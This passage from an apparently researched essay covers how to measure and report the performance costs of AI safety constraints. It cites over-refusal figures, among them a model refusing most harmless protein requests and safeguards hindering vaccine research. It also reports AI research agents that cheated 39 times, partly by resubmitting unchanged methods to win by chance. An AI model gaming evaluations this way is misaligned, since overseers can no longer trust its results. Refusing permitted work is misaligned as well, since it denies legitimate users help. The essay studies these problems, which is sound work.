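| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 46.3 |

If only the refusals about harmless proteins are unintended, Grok 4.20 has one of the lower rates of unintended refusal. If a virologist should get help with all three, Grok wrongly refuses almost half of the requests. Publishing both columns lets readers apply their own view of which requests a model should answer.

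Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse the most dangerous requests from all general users, answer riskier research questions only for verified scientists, and answer everything else for everyone. Under that policy, refusing such a research question would be intended for an anonymous user but not for a verified virologist. A developer could report the two groups separately, but it would have to know who its users are.

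Many people share in these decisions, often without saying so. Fifteen specialists wrote the *BioTIER* requests and decided which ones a model should refuse. In the detoxification experiments, the annotators who labeled the comments in effect decided which dialects the model would handle badly. For a commercial model, the developer usually makes the final decision. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they meant any harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company did this voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use. If those researchers were developing a vaccine, the cutoff unintentionally hindered their work, and Anthropic might never learn this from its own records.

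### Benefits by group

Costs alone can't show whether a constraint is fair, because its benefits are unevenly distributed too. When a biologist loses an hour to a filter, the protection goes mostly to other people. If the filter stops an engineered epidemic, nearly everyone who benefits will never have asked the model a biology question, and many will never have used it. A report that listed only the costs to biologists would make a worthwhile filter look like discrimination against their profession.

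A model's safety constraints can also harm people who never use it. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes answering the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine and asking three AI systems for guidance. The post is about what happens when biological safeguards restrict legitimate work like this. If safeguards delayed a successful vaccine, people at risk of the disease would be harmed most.

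A developer can answer the objection by reporting both sides for each group. Welbl and colleagues did this in part when they prompted their filtered model in two dialects and estimated how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Dialect of the prompt | Toxic before filtering (%) | Toxic after filtering (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 72 | 22 | 50 |
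| White-aligned English | 59 | 14 | 45 |

By this measure, the filter helped speakers of African American English slightly more, but it also had a larger cost for them. However, these figures came from a classifier with a known bias against the dialect. When people rated 100 samples for each model and dialect, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. The standard errors were up to 0.04, so the ratings are consistent with equal benefits. If the benefits were equal, it would be hard to argue that better protection justifies the larger cost to speakers of African American English.

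Yoon and colleagues found that many of the non-English languages they tested had both a smaller safety gain and a higher cost than English. Speakers of those languages therefore bear an extra cost with no extra safety benefit to offset it.

A model can refuse more harmless requests without becoming safer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of requests about harmless proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both versions refused every request at the highest risk level, so Weidener and colleagues found no safety gain there to offset the added refusals. By contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous requests in *BioTIER* rose by 28 percentage points, the rate at which it answered harmless ones changed by at most about 2 points.

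The benefit to people outside the user base is much harder to measure because it consists mainly of rare disasters that don't happen. A developer can report the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, but that share overstates the benefit if the same help is available elsewhere. In *BioTIER*, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with few safeguards, answered 379 of the 398 requests it should have refused. *BioTIER* scored whether the answers contained what the user had asked for, but not whether they were accurate or usable. The protection the public gets from a stricter model's refusals therefore depends on how much better its answers would have been than those available elsewhere.

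## Summaries and sample sizes that reveal rare large losses

A cost table with twenty tasks and eight runs has 160 entries. Few readers will study them all, so the developer has to summarize them in a few numbers. Several common summaries hide a severe loss on one task in twenty. The entries can also mislead, because a developer who trains only a few times may never see an occasional failed run, and one who tests many tasks will usually find one that looks bad by chance.

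### One cost table summarized seven ways

Yuan's experiment with three tasks and eight runs produced 24 costs. In percentage points, from the largest gain to the largest loss, they are:

−2.5, −1.3, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 1.9, 1.9, 2.5, 2.5, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.8, 4.4, 5.0, 6.3, 16.9, 24.4, 27.5, 29.4, 30.6, 31.9, 35.6, 45.0

All eight costs above 10 points come from routing. The right-hand column below adds 17 invented tasks, each with the same eight costs as extraction, so that routing is one task in twenty instead of one in three.

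| Summary (points, except for the share) | Yuan's 3 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4 | 2.2 |
| Median (the middle cost) | 3.4 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean (mean of the middle half) | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| 90th percentile | 31.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 38.9 | 17.2 |
| Worst task, averaged over runs | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Share of tasks losing more than 5 points on average | 33% | 5% |

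The 90th percentile is the smallest number that at least 90% of the costs do not exceed. The average of the worst tenth has the name conditional value at risk in finance. A tenth of 24 costs is 2.4 costs, so the two largest count in full and the third counts for 0.4:

(45.0 + 35.6 + 0.4 × 31.9) / 2.4 = 38.9

With twenty tasks, the mean, median, interquartile mean and 90th percentile all look harmless. The 90th percentile would still be 3.8 if routing had lost 90 points in every run, because routing accounts for only 5% of the losses and they all lie above the cutoff. The average of the worst tenth does depend on the size of routing's eight losses, but it mixes them with eight much smaller ones. Reporting the worst task's loss together with the share of tasks over the limit is more useful, because readers can work out that one task in twenty lost 30 points.

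A summary of all the costs together can't separate a bad task from a bad run. In the invented table with a mean cost of 1, the worst tenth of the costs averages 20 points, and both costs in that tenth come from translation. This average doesn't reveal the fourth run, which lost at least 10 points on every task. If each run's costs are first averaged over its tasks, the fourth run stands out with an average of 13.6 points. A report therefore needs one tail summary for tasks and another for runs.

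### Performance profiles and the interquartile mean

A performance profile shows the whole distribution. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it for programs that learn to play Atari games, which researchers usually trained only 3 to 10 times. For every possible score, the profile gives the share of runs, over all games, that did better. For costs, it gives the share greater than each possible limit:

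| Costs greater than | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan's 3 tasks | 79% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 4% |
| 20 tasks | 44% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

A reader can apply any limit to a profile, including one that the developer didn't choose. A constraint whose curve is below another's at every limit causes fewer large losses, however the reader defines "large", but in practice the curves often cross. A profile pools tasks and runs, so the 4% of costs above 20 points could come from one task that fails almost every time or from many tasks that fail occasionally. Drawing a separate curve for each task distinguishes these cases.

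Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a headline number. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. A few games can dominate the ordinary mean, and some programs scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. The median stays the same even if a program scores zero on nearly half of the games. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. In a cost table, however, it drops the rare large losses, because they are in the highest quarter. The interquartile mean is a good estimate of the typical cost, but it should never be the only number in a report on safety constraints.

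Another of their measures, the optimality gap, suits costs better. It is the average shortfall from a target score, with no credit for exceeding the target. If the target is the baseline's score, the gap is the average cost with every gain counted as zero. In the invented table with a mean cost of 1 point, the gap is 6.4 points.

### Typical performance and reliability

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure two kinds of variation between training runs. They use the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) for ordinary spread. Because that range leaves out both tails, they add "risk across runs", the conditional value at risk of the runs' final performance.

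The algorithm with the best typical performance was not always the most reliable. On seven simulated control tasks with 30 runs each, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable by every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. By analogy, the safety constraint with the lowest typical cost may not have the mildest failures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses these reliability measures.

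The Atari data had only five runs per game, so the worst tenth is half a run, and its average is the score of the worst run. If one run in ten fails, the worst of five is usually one that didn't fail.

### Failures that a few runs miss

If a share *p* of training runs fail, independently of one another, the chance that *n* runs include no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of runs that fail | No failure in 3 runs | No failure in 5 runs | No failure in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
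|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 13% | 2% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one in three of their Greek training runs scores about 8 points low. If so, a team that repeated the training with three new seeds would have a 30% chance of seeing no low-scoring run.

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure. With 95% confidence, the rate is below

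1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. None of Yuan's eight runs lost more than 5 points on extraction, but eight runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Extraction passed its equivalence test because that test concerns the average over runs, which a rare failure may barely change.

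Researchers more often use this calculation for prompts than for training runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful answer put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. Prompts are cheap, but each training run may be expensive. A developer who can afford only five runs and sees no failure can rule out only failure rates above 45%, and can publish that figure at no extra cost.

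Adding tasks doesn't make it easier to detect a failure that affects a whole run. Five runs on twenty tasks give 100 measurements, but such a failure still has only five chances to appear. The limit also applies only to the training the developer repeated. If customers fine-tune the model on their own data, their runs may fail more often.

### The false worst task

Chance can also create a large loss where none exists. Suppose a constraint has no effect on any of 20 tasks, and each measured cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some costs will come out above zero and others below, and the largest will on average be 3.7 points. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for picking the highest of *N* noisy estimates:

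expected overestimate = standard error × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 20 draws it is 1.87.

| Number of tasks | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent cost of the worst task (points) | 0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Testing more tasks makes it easier to find a hidden loss, but it also makes the worst task look worse. The average of the worst tenth has the same bias. With 20 tasks on which the constraint causes no loss, it is the average of the two largest measurement errors, about 3.3 points.

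In public rankings of language models, the top model tends to look better than it is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on half of each benchmark's questions and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points. The paper's correction, which repeatedly draws random samples of the questions and ranks the models again, cut the error to 0.73 points. Models near the bottom tend to look worse than they are for the same reason, as does the worst task in a cost report. The correction would need changes to work on a cost table, because it assumes that every model answers the same questions, while each task has its own.

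### Retesting the worst tasks

The simplest remedy is to test the worst few tasks again with new questions and new training runs. Reusing the old questions or models would repeat the effect of an unfavorable question set or an unlucky seed. The developer should also keep the new result separate from the first. In the example with no true loss, the new result would average zero, but averaging it with the first would leave an apparent loss of about 1.9 points.

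Retesting only the task with the largest estimated loss can miss the task with the largest true loss. Suppose one of the 20 tasks has a true loss of 5 points and the other 19 have none. With a standard error of 2 points, the damaged task ranks worst about 72% of the time and among the worst three about 91% of the time. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, notes that some researchers define selection error by comparing the chosen option's estimate with its own true value, while others compare it with the true value of the best option. Retesting the task that looks worst shows how large its loss is, but not whether another task has a larger one.

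### Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who can't retest can demand stronger evidence before calling a loss real. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would flag any task with a measured loss above 3.3 points. If the constraint caused no loss on any of 20 tasks, this test would still flag at least one of them 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 tasks, which raises the threshold to 5.6 points and keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. It also lowers the chance of flagging a task with a true loss of 5 points from 80% to 38%.

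For comparisons among many algorithms, Chan and colleagues recommend limiting the expected share of flagged results that are false. This goal is more sensible for choosing tasks to retest, because a false alarm leads to one more test, while a missed loss may reach users.

Yuan made no such correction and did not need one, because the main claim held only if every task passed, and adding tasks makes that less likely to happen by luck.

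### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each task's estimate toward the average over all tasks, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that it can replace the classical corrections, which leave the estimates where they are and widen the intervals around them. A standard formula, which *PEBS* (2026) applies to individual human raters, is

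pooled cost = *w* × measured cost + (1 − *w*) × average cost, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

Here τ² is the variance of the true costs across tasks, and *V* is the square of the task's standard error. If both τ and the standard error are 2 points, *w* is one half. With an average cost of zero, the false loss of 3.7 points then shrinks to about 1.9.

The formula shrinks real losses too. Suppose 19 tasks have a measured loss of zero and one has a real loss of 20 points, which the test happens to measure exactly. The average is 1 and the variance between tasks is 20. With a standard error of 2 points, the pooled estimate for the damaged task is 16.8. With a standard error of 5 points, it is 9.4, less than half the true loss.

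Small tests are most exposed to this error. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a form of pooling because it makes scores more stable for tasks with few questions. Tests of uncommon languages or specialist work often have few questions, so pooling could hide a failure where a developer has the least data.

Clinical researchers face a similar difficulty when they combine subgroups of patients. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review, describes methods that pool less when subgroups differ greatly, and others that pool only within clusters of similar subgroups. Either would shrink a real outlier less, if it is distinguishable from noise in the data. A report that uses pooling should print the unpooled costs beside the pooled ones.

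### Splitting the variation by source

Whether to add tasks, runs or questions depends on which of them causes most of the variation. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits a score's variance into parts. For a cost table, the split is

cost = overall mean + effect of the task + effect of the run + interaction

The effect of the run is positive if that run is worse at everything. The interaction is whatever remains, such as a run that is unusually bad at one task. Applied to Yuan's table, the standard calculation gives:

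| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 16.2 | 91% |
| Run | 0 | 0% |
| Interaction, including noise | 5.2 | 9% |

The estimate for runs was slightly below zero, which counts as zero. Yuan's data therefore give no evidence of runs that were good or bad on all tasks, so each task needs its own check. However, three tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the interaction figure describes none of them well, because the standard deviation between runs was 8.2 points for routing, 2.3 for extraction and 1.6 for tool calls.

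Within one task, questions add another source of error. With *R* runs and *I* questions, the variance of the task's average cost is roughly

*V*(runs)/*R* + *V*(questions)/*I* + *V*(runs and questions)/(*R* × *I*)

where the last term covers answers that change on a particular question in a particular run. More questions do nothing to reduce the first term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use an AI judge, where extra questions can't remove a judge's tendency to favor a particular system. Yuan's published intervals imply these standard errors:

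| Task | From 8 runs (points) | From 160 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tool calls | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Routing | 2.9 | 2.9 |

If the two sources of error are independent, the combined error for tool calls is about 1.2 points. Doubling the runs would reduce it to 1.1, and doubling the questions would reduce it to 0.9. For routing, doubling either one would reduce the error by the same amount.

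*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends making such projections from a small pilot study before running the full one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating text with language models, uses the same two steps. The number of training runs is likely to be the pilot's weak point in cost studies, because three or four runs give a very rough estimate of a variance. For the final interval, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for new seeds and new test questions together, whereas Yuan calculated a separate interval for each.

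Part of the variation between questions comes from randomness in the model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in most comparisons between two models, this randomness adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

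### Constrained and unconstrained runs with the same seeds

Giving a constrained model and its unconstrained twin the same seed makes the estimated cost more precise if their scores are positively correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of runs. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have correlation ρ, then *r* paired runs are as informative about the average difference as

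*r* / (1 − ρ)

unpaired runs. At a correlation of 0.8, pairing makes each run worth five. At zero it makes no difference, and at −0.2 it wastes about a sixth of the runs.

Sharma ran an economic simulator with and without a basic income, and the correlations over 22 seeds ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With 44 runs, the measured effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so the effect was distinguishable from zero only with pairing. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the simulator toward a particular kind of economy, with or without the basic income. Nobody has shown that safety training of language models behaves this way, so a developer should measure the correlation in a pilot before relying on it.

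Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that detecting a difference of 3.2 points, with their standard deviation of 4.4, would take about 40 seeds for each of two training methods. Pairing the runs could reduce this to about eight pairs if the paired results had a correlation of 0.8, or slightly more after allowing for the small sample.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also recommends shared seeds, but it overstates their benefit because it adds standard deviations in the unpaired case when it should add variances. It advises seeding every source of randomness. This matters when a safety constraint adds training data, because the extra examples change the shuffled order of the whole set, even with the same seed. Shuffling the ordinary and safety examples separately keeps the ordinary examples in the same order in both runs.

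Very small samples are insufficient even when they are paired. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained image and text classifiers in three pairs and tested the differences by randomly flipping their signs. Three differences have only eight combinations of signs, so even if all three have the same sign, the two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 0.25. Du suggests that five or more pairs would be enough to detect moderate effects, but with five the minimum is still 0.0625, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six.

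Pairing constrained and baseline runs by seed improves only the estimate of the average loss from the constraint. If a constraint ruins one run in ten, it takes 29 constrained runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one ruined run, with or without pairing.

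## What papers, developers and rules require today

A researcher can meet the statistical requirements of a leading machine learning conference without training a model more than once. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that leave out its checklist, which includes a question about error bars. Authors can answer yes if the results behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should state what variation the error bars cover, but covering only the choice of test questions would qualify. Authors can also answer no and give a reason, such as the amount of computing needed, which is generally not grounds for rejection.

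### Conference checklists

The NeurIPS question used to focus on repeated training. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes the 2021 version, which gave error bars over random seeds as its example. Recht objects to the statistical rules NeurIPS has added since, but thinks the original question was reasonable because some training methods give stable results and others give results that vary widely. An earlier *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* included the exact number of training and evaluation runs among the items to report.

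The 2026 checklist has no question directly about that number, but it does have one about whether the project used more computing power than the published experiments, for example on failed ones. From an honest answer, readers would learn that discarded runs might exist, but not how many there were or how badly they did.

ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language technology, has a question better suited to costs. Authors must say whether readers can tell if a result is a single run, an average or a maximum. Another question is about the languages and demographic groups a dataset covers, but authors can answer it without giving a score for any group. Here too, authors may answer no if they justify it.

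Two papers from 2026 show how authors use this freedom. *ML-AutoResearch*, on training AI agents to do machine learning research, explains that repeating full training runs was "not feasible under our compute budget", which may be unavoidable for a large model. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* averages three seeds but gives no error bars, although printing all three scores would have shown readers the spread without any more runs.

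A partial solution is to repeat only the stage of training that takes little compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies alignment training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Most of its results come from a single model because retraining takes a lot of compute, but it repeats the final fine-tuning five times for one 12-billion-parameter model. This measures how much results vary between fine-tuning runs. It can't detect an unlucky run of the earlier alignment training, because all five repeats start from the same model.

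### How often papers report uncertainty

*EvalSafetyGap* reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure covers any kind of uncertainty, so the share that used several training runs was probably lower.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies 85 articles on language technology from a 2021 search. Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed, and another 24 varied only the seed when comparing models. The paper describes both practices as risky, but the second is less of a problem for a cost table, which is meant to show how results change with the seed. The search covered only articles that mention random seeds, so these counts don't show how common either practice is across the whole field.

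Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 94%, the creators acknowledged uncertainty, typically through a disclaimer, but few repeated their evaluations. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate.

Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting such rates for how often people make each kind of request:

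estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those about sexual content. These categories make up 0.79% and 5.93% of real requests, so the formula gives exposures of 0.15% and 0.90%. The published values are 1.15% and 0.12%, which puts the two categories in the wrong order. Readers can find the mistake because the paper includes the refusal rates and shares as well as the results. The same weighting works for wrongful refusals.

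Some safety scores even reward a model for treating harmless cases as dangerous. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

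F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. A constraint that made a model label every record unsafe could therefore look like a safety improvement. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off can come from testing too few models. Among their first seven models, those that were safer when asked to carry out harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records (rank correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

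### A capability check that passes ten-point losses

Safety researchers often test a few general skills to check that a new method hasn't ruined the model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used such a check while AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten safety problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, aiming for the highest safety scores. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.

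Every trained model also answered the same 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, as stand-ins for general ability. Chen and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval for each score before and after training, and rejected a method only if the later interval was entirely below the earlier one.

The best method for each of the ten problems passed the capability check. MMLU scores fell in two cases and GSM8K scores in three, including one GSM8K loss of 10 points. IFEval scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that a score has to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the check rejects a method, and that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged."

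The limit is this high partly because the tests are small and partly because requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If both scores are near 70%, with the same standard error *s*, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.92*s*, while an ordinary test needs a difference of 2.77*s*. Comparing the models question by question lowers the limit further. The last column assumes that training changed the model's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 20% of the questions.

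| Questions | Loss needed to fail the check (points) | Loss needed for significance, unpaired | Loss needed for significance, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.4 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Under these assumptions, an ordinary test of 200 questions would have detected all five large IFEval losses, and a paired test could have detected them more clearly using the same questions.

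All ten scores fell, which is also hard to explain by chance. If training had no effect, ten independent scores would all fall only once in 1,024 attempts. These scores were not fully independent, because the experiments used only five starting models, and one lucky score before training could make several trained models look worse. But even five independent scores would all fall only once in 32. Sun and colleagues' LoRA experiments also had their largest losses on IFEval, so the evidence that this kind of training harms exact instruction following is fairly good.

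The check may have contributed to these losses, though the experiment didn't test this. The agents looked for the highest safety score among methods that passed, so a method that lowered instruction following by 10 points had no disadvantage compared with one that left it unchanged. A search like this will tend to select methods that use up the permitted loss whenever doing so improves safety.

An equivalence test would put the burden of proof on the method. Using fewer questions makes Chen and colleagues' check easier to pass but an equivalence test harder. The formula based on Singh's work requires about 690 questions when the limit is 5 points and 20% of the answers change.

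The choice of tests also leaves some losses unmeasured. Chen and colleagues say that their methods may harm skills they didn't test. A loss in translation, for instance, could go unnoticed. Their MMLU test would also miss many wrongful refusals, because it counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer, so the model cannot refuse. This scoring rule could have hidden much of the MMLU loss that Mou and colleagues found after training Llama on safety data alone. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that increased wrongful refusals.

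General knowledge only partly predicts practical skill. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with higher combined MMLU and GPQA scores tended to do better at simulated customer-service tasks that require tools, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a constraint that preserves one model's knowledge also preserves its ability to use tools.

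The agents also showed why a report should give the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Even without cheating, each winning method's safety score is probably too high because the method was the best of roughly 150, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

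### System cards

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

This arrangement solves the problem of finding a baseline. On any test that both forms take under the same conditions,

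cost of the additional safeguards = Mythos score − Fable score

Both forms have the same trained weights, so differences between training runs can't affect the comparison. But it leaves out the cost of the safety training they share. Outsiders would also find the comparison hard to run, because the earlier Mythos 5 went only to selected partners at first, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

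Readers need to know which form of a model produced each score. In June 2026, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three places where "Mythos" should have been "Fable". A customer who mistook a Mythos score for a Fable score could overestimate how well Fable, the public model, would do in a field where safeguards intervene. Some results carry over more easily from one form to the other. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic tested Mythos for misaligned behavior and inferred that Fable's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies in the model itself, but not for the performance lost to a filter that only one form has.

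Older cards from other developers give some information about wrongful refusals. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 has separate scores for avoiding unsafe answers and for not refusing harmless requests. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the change in unjustified refusals since Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison can't show how much of the change a constraint caused, because the two models differ in many other ways.

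### Results by group and by test item

The idea of publishing a standard document with each model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed a short card with a model's intended uses, its test data and separate results for relevant groups and combinations of groups. One of its examples gives a smile detector's error rates for younger and older men and women. NeurIPS (2026) lists model cards among the recommended templates in its handbook for authors and reviewers.

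A model card of this kind describes how well a model works for each group, but it doesn't show how much a constraint reduces performance for that group. If a safety-trained model answers 80% of one group's questions correctly and 90% of another's, the gap may have existed before safety training. To calculate the reduction, a reader would need the same table for the baseline model.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break down results by the features of the problems and release the result for every test item. Item-level results would resolve several of the uncertainties in published cost studies. For example, they would show how many of the GPQA answers from Huang and colleagues' model changed from right to wrong after safety training, and how many changed from wrong to right. Readers could also regroup the questions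 by subject or language.

### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework recommends that organizations include measures of uncertainty when they assess performance. It also recognizes that protections can have drawbacks. One of its examples is that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, much as differential privacy did for the rare digit in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment. The framework leaves organizations to decide how to weigh such trade-offs.

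Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a statistical tool called HiBayES in 2025. It fits hierarchical models, which use partial pooling, so it too can underestimate a real loss on one unusual task.

The main laws and codes for advanced AI deal with severe risks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and to report this work to regulators. Developers who follow the code must explain why their safeguards are adequate, but they don't have to report how much those safeguards worsen performance in ordinary use.

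California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Developers must also publish basic information about each new frontier model, including its intended uses and the languages it supports. A developer can meet the language requirement by listing Korean, even if the model's safeguards make its answers in Korean much less useful. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports too.

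These duties fit the laws' purpose of preventing disasters. But while a developer may have to explain the added risk when it weakens a filter, it has no comparable duty to publish the effect on legitimate biologists when it tightens the filter and blocks more of them.

The table summarizes what each practice or rule provides or asks for.

| Source | By task | By run | By test item | By group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
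| NeurIPS checklist | No specific request | What the error bars cover | No specific request | Discussion of fairness, but no scores |
| ACL Rolling Review checklist | No specific request | Whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum | Number of test examples | Groups in the data, but no scores |
| Chen and colleagues' capability check | Three tests of general skills | One winning method for each safety problem | Scores calculated over fixed questions | Not part of the check |
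| Comparing Fable with Mythos | Any test that both forms take | One trained model | Possible if Anthropic releases the answers | Possible if the tests have group labels |
| Mitchell and colleagues' model cards | Results for the intended uses | No specific request | No specific request | Performance by group, but not the cost of a constraint |
| Burnell and colleagues' proposal | Results by type of problem | No specific request | Every result | Possible if the items have group labels |
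| EU code, SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty to report the cost | No duty to report the cost | No duty to report the cost | No duty to report the cost |

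## A proposed form of report, with a worked example

A cost report should state what it compares, fix its tasks in advance, list every run and count the failed ones. It should also show the worst losses beside the average, test any claim of "no cost", identify the people who depend on the tasks with the worst losses, and release the result for each question. This eight-part form is a new proposal that no conference or regulator has adopted. Most of it requires no extra model training.

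### The comparison and the tasks

The report should begin with the baseline and the strength of the constraint. In the contract-drafting example, the same penalty had a cost of −5 points measured against the earlier model and 25 points measured against the twin, so a cost means little without a named baseline. The report should also give the safety gained at that strength. Otherwise a developer could accurately quote the protection from a strong penalty alongside the cost of a weak one.

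The developer should choose the tasks before training and post the list where an outside service records the date. Some should be stress tests, which are tasks that call for answers unlike what the reference model usually produces. The developer can find them by looking for correct answers that contain tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability. The report should summarize stress tests separately from the tasks the developer expects users to bring, because a combined average depends too much on how many of each kind the developer included.

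The developer should choose the main measure in advance too. Verma compared several methods for stabilizing one model's training. COMBO had the best validation score at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest reward over the full 100 steps. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called either method the best.

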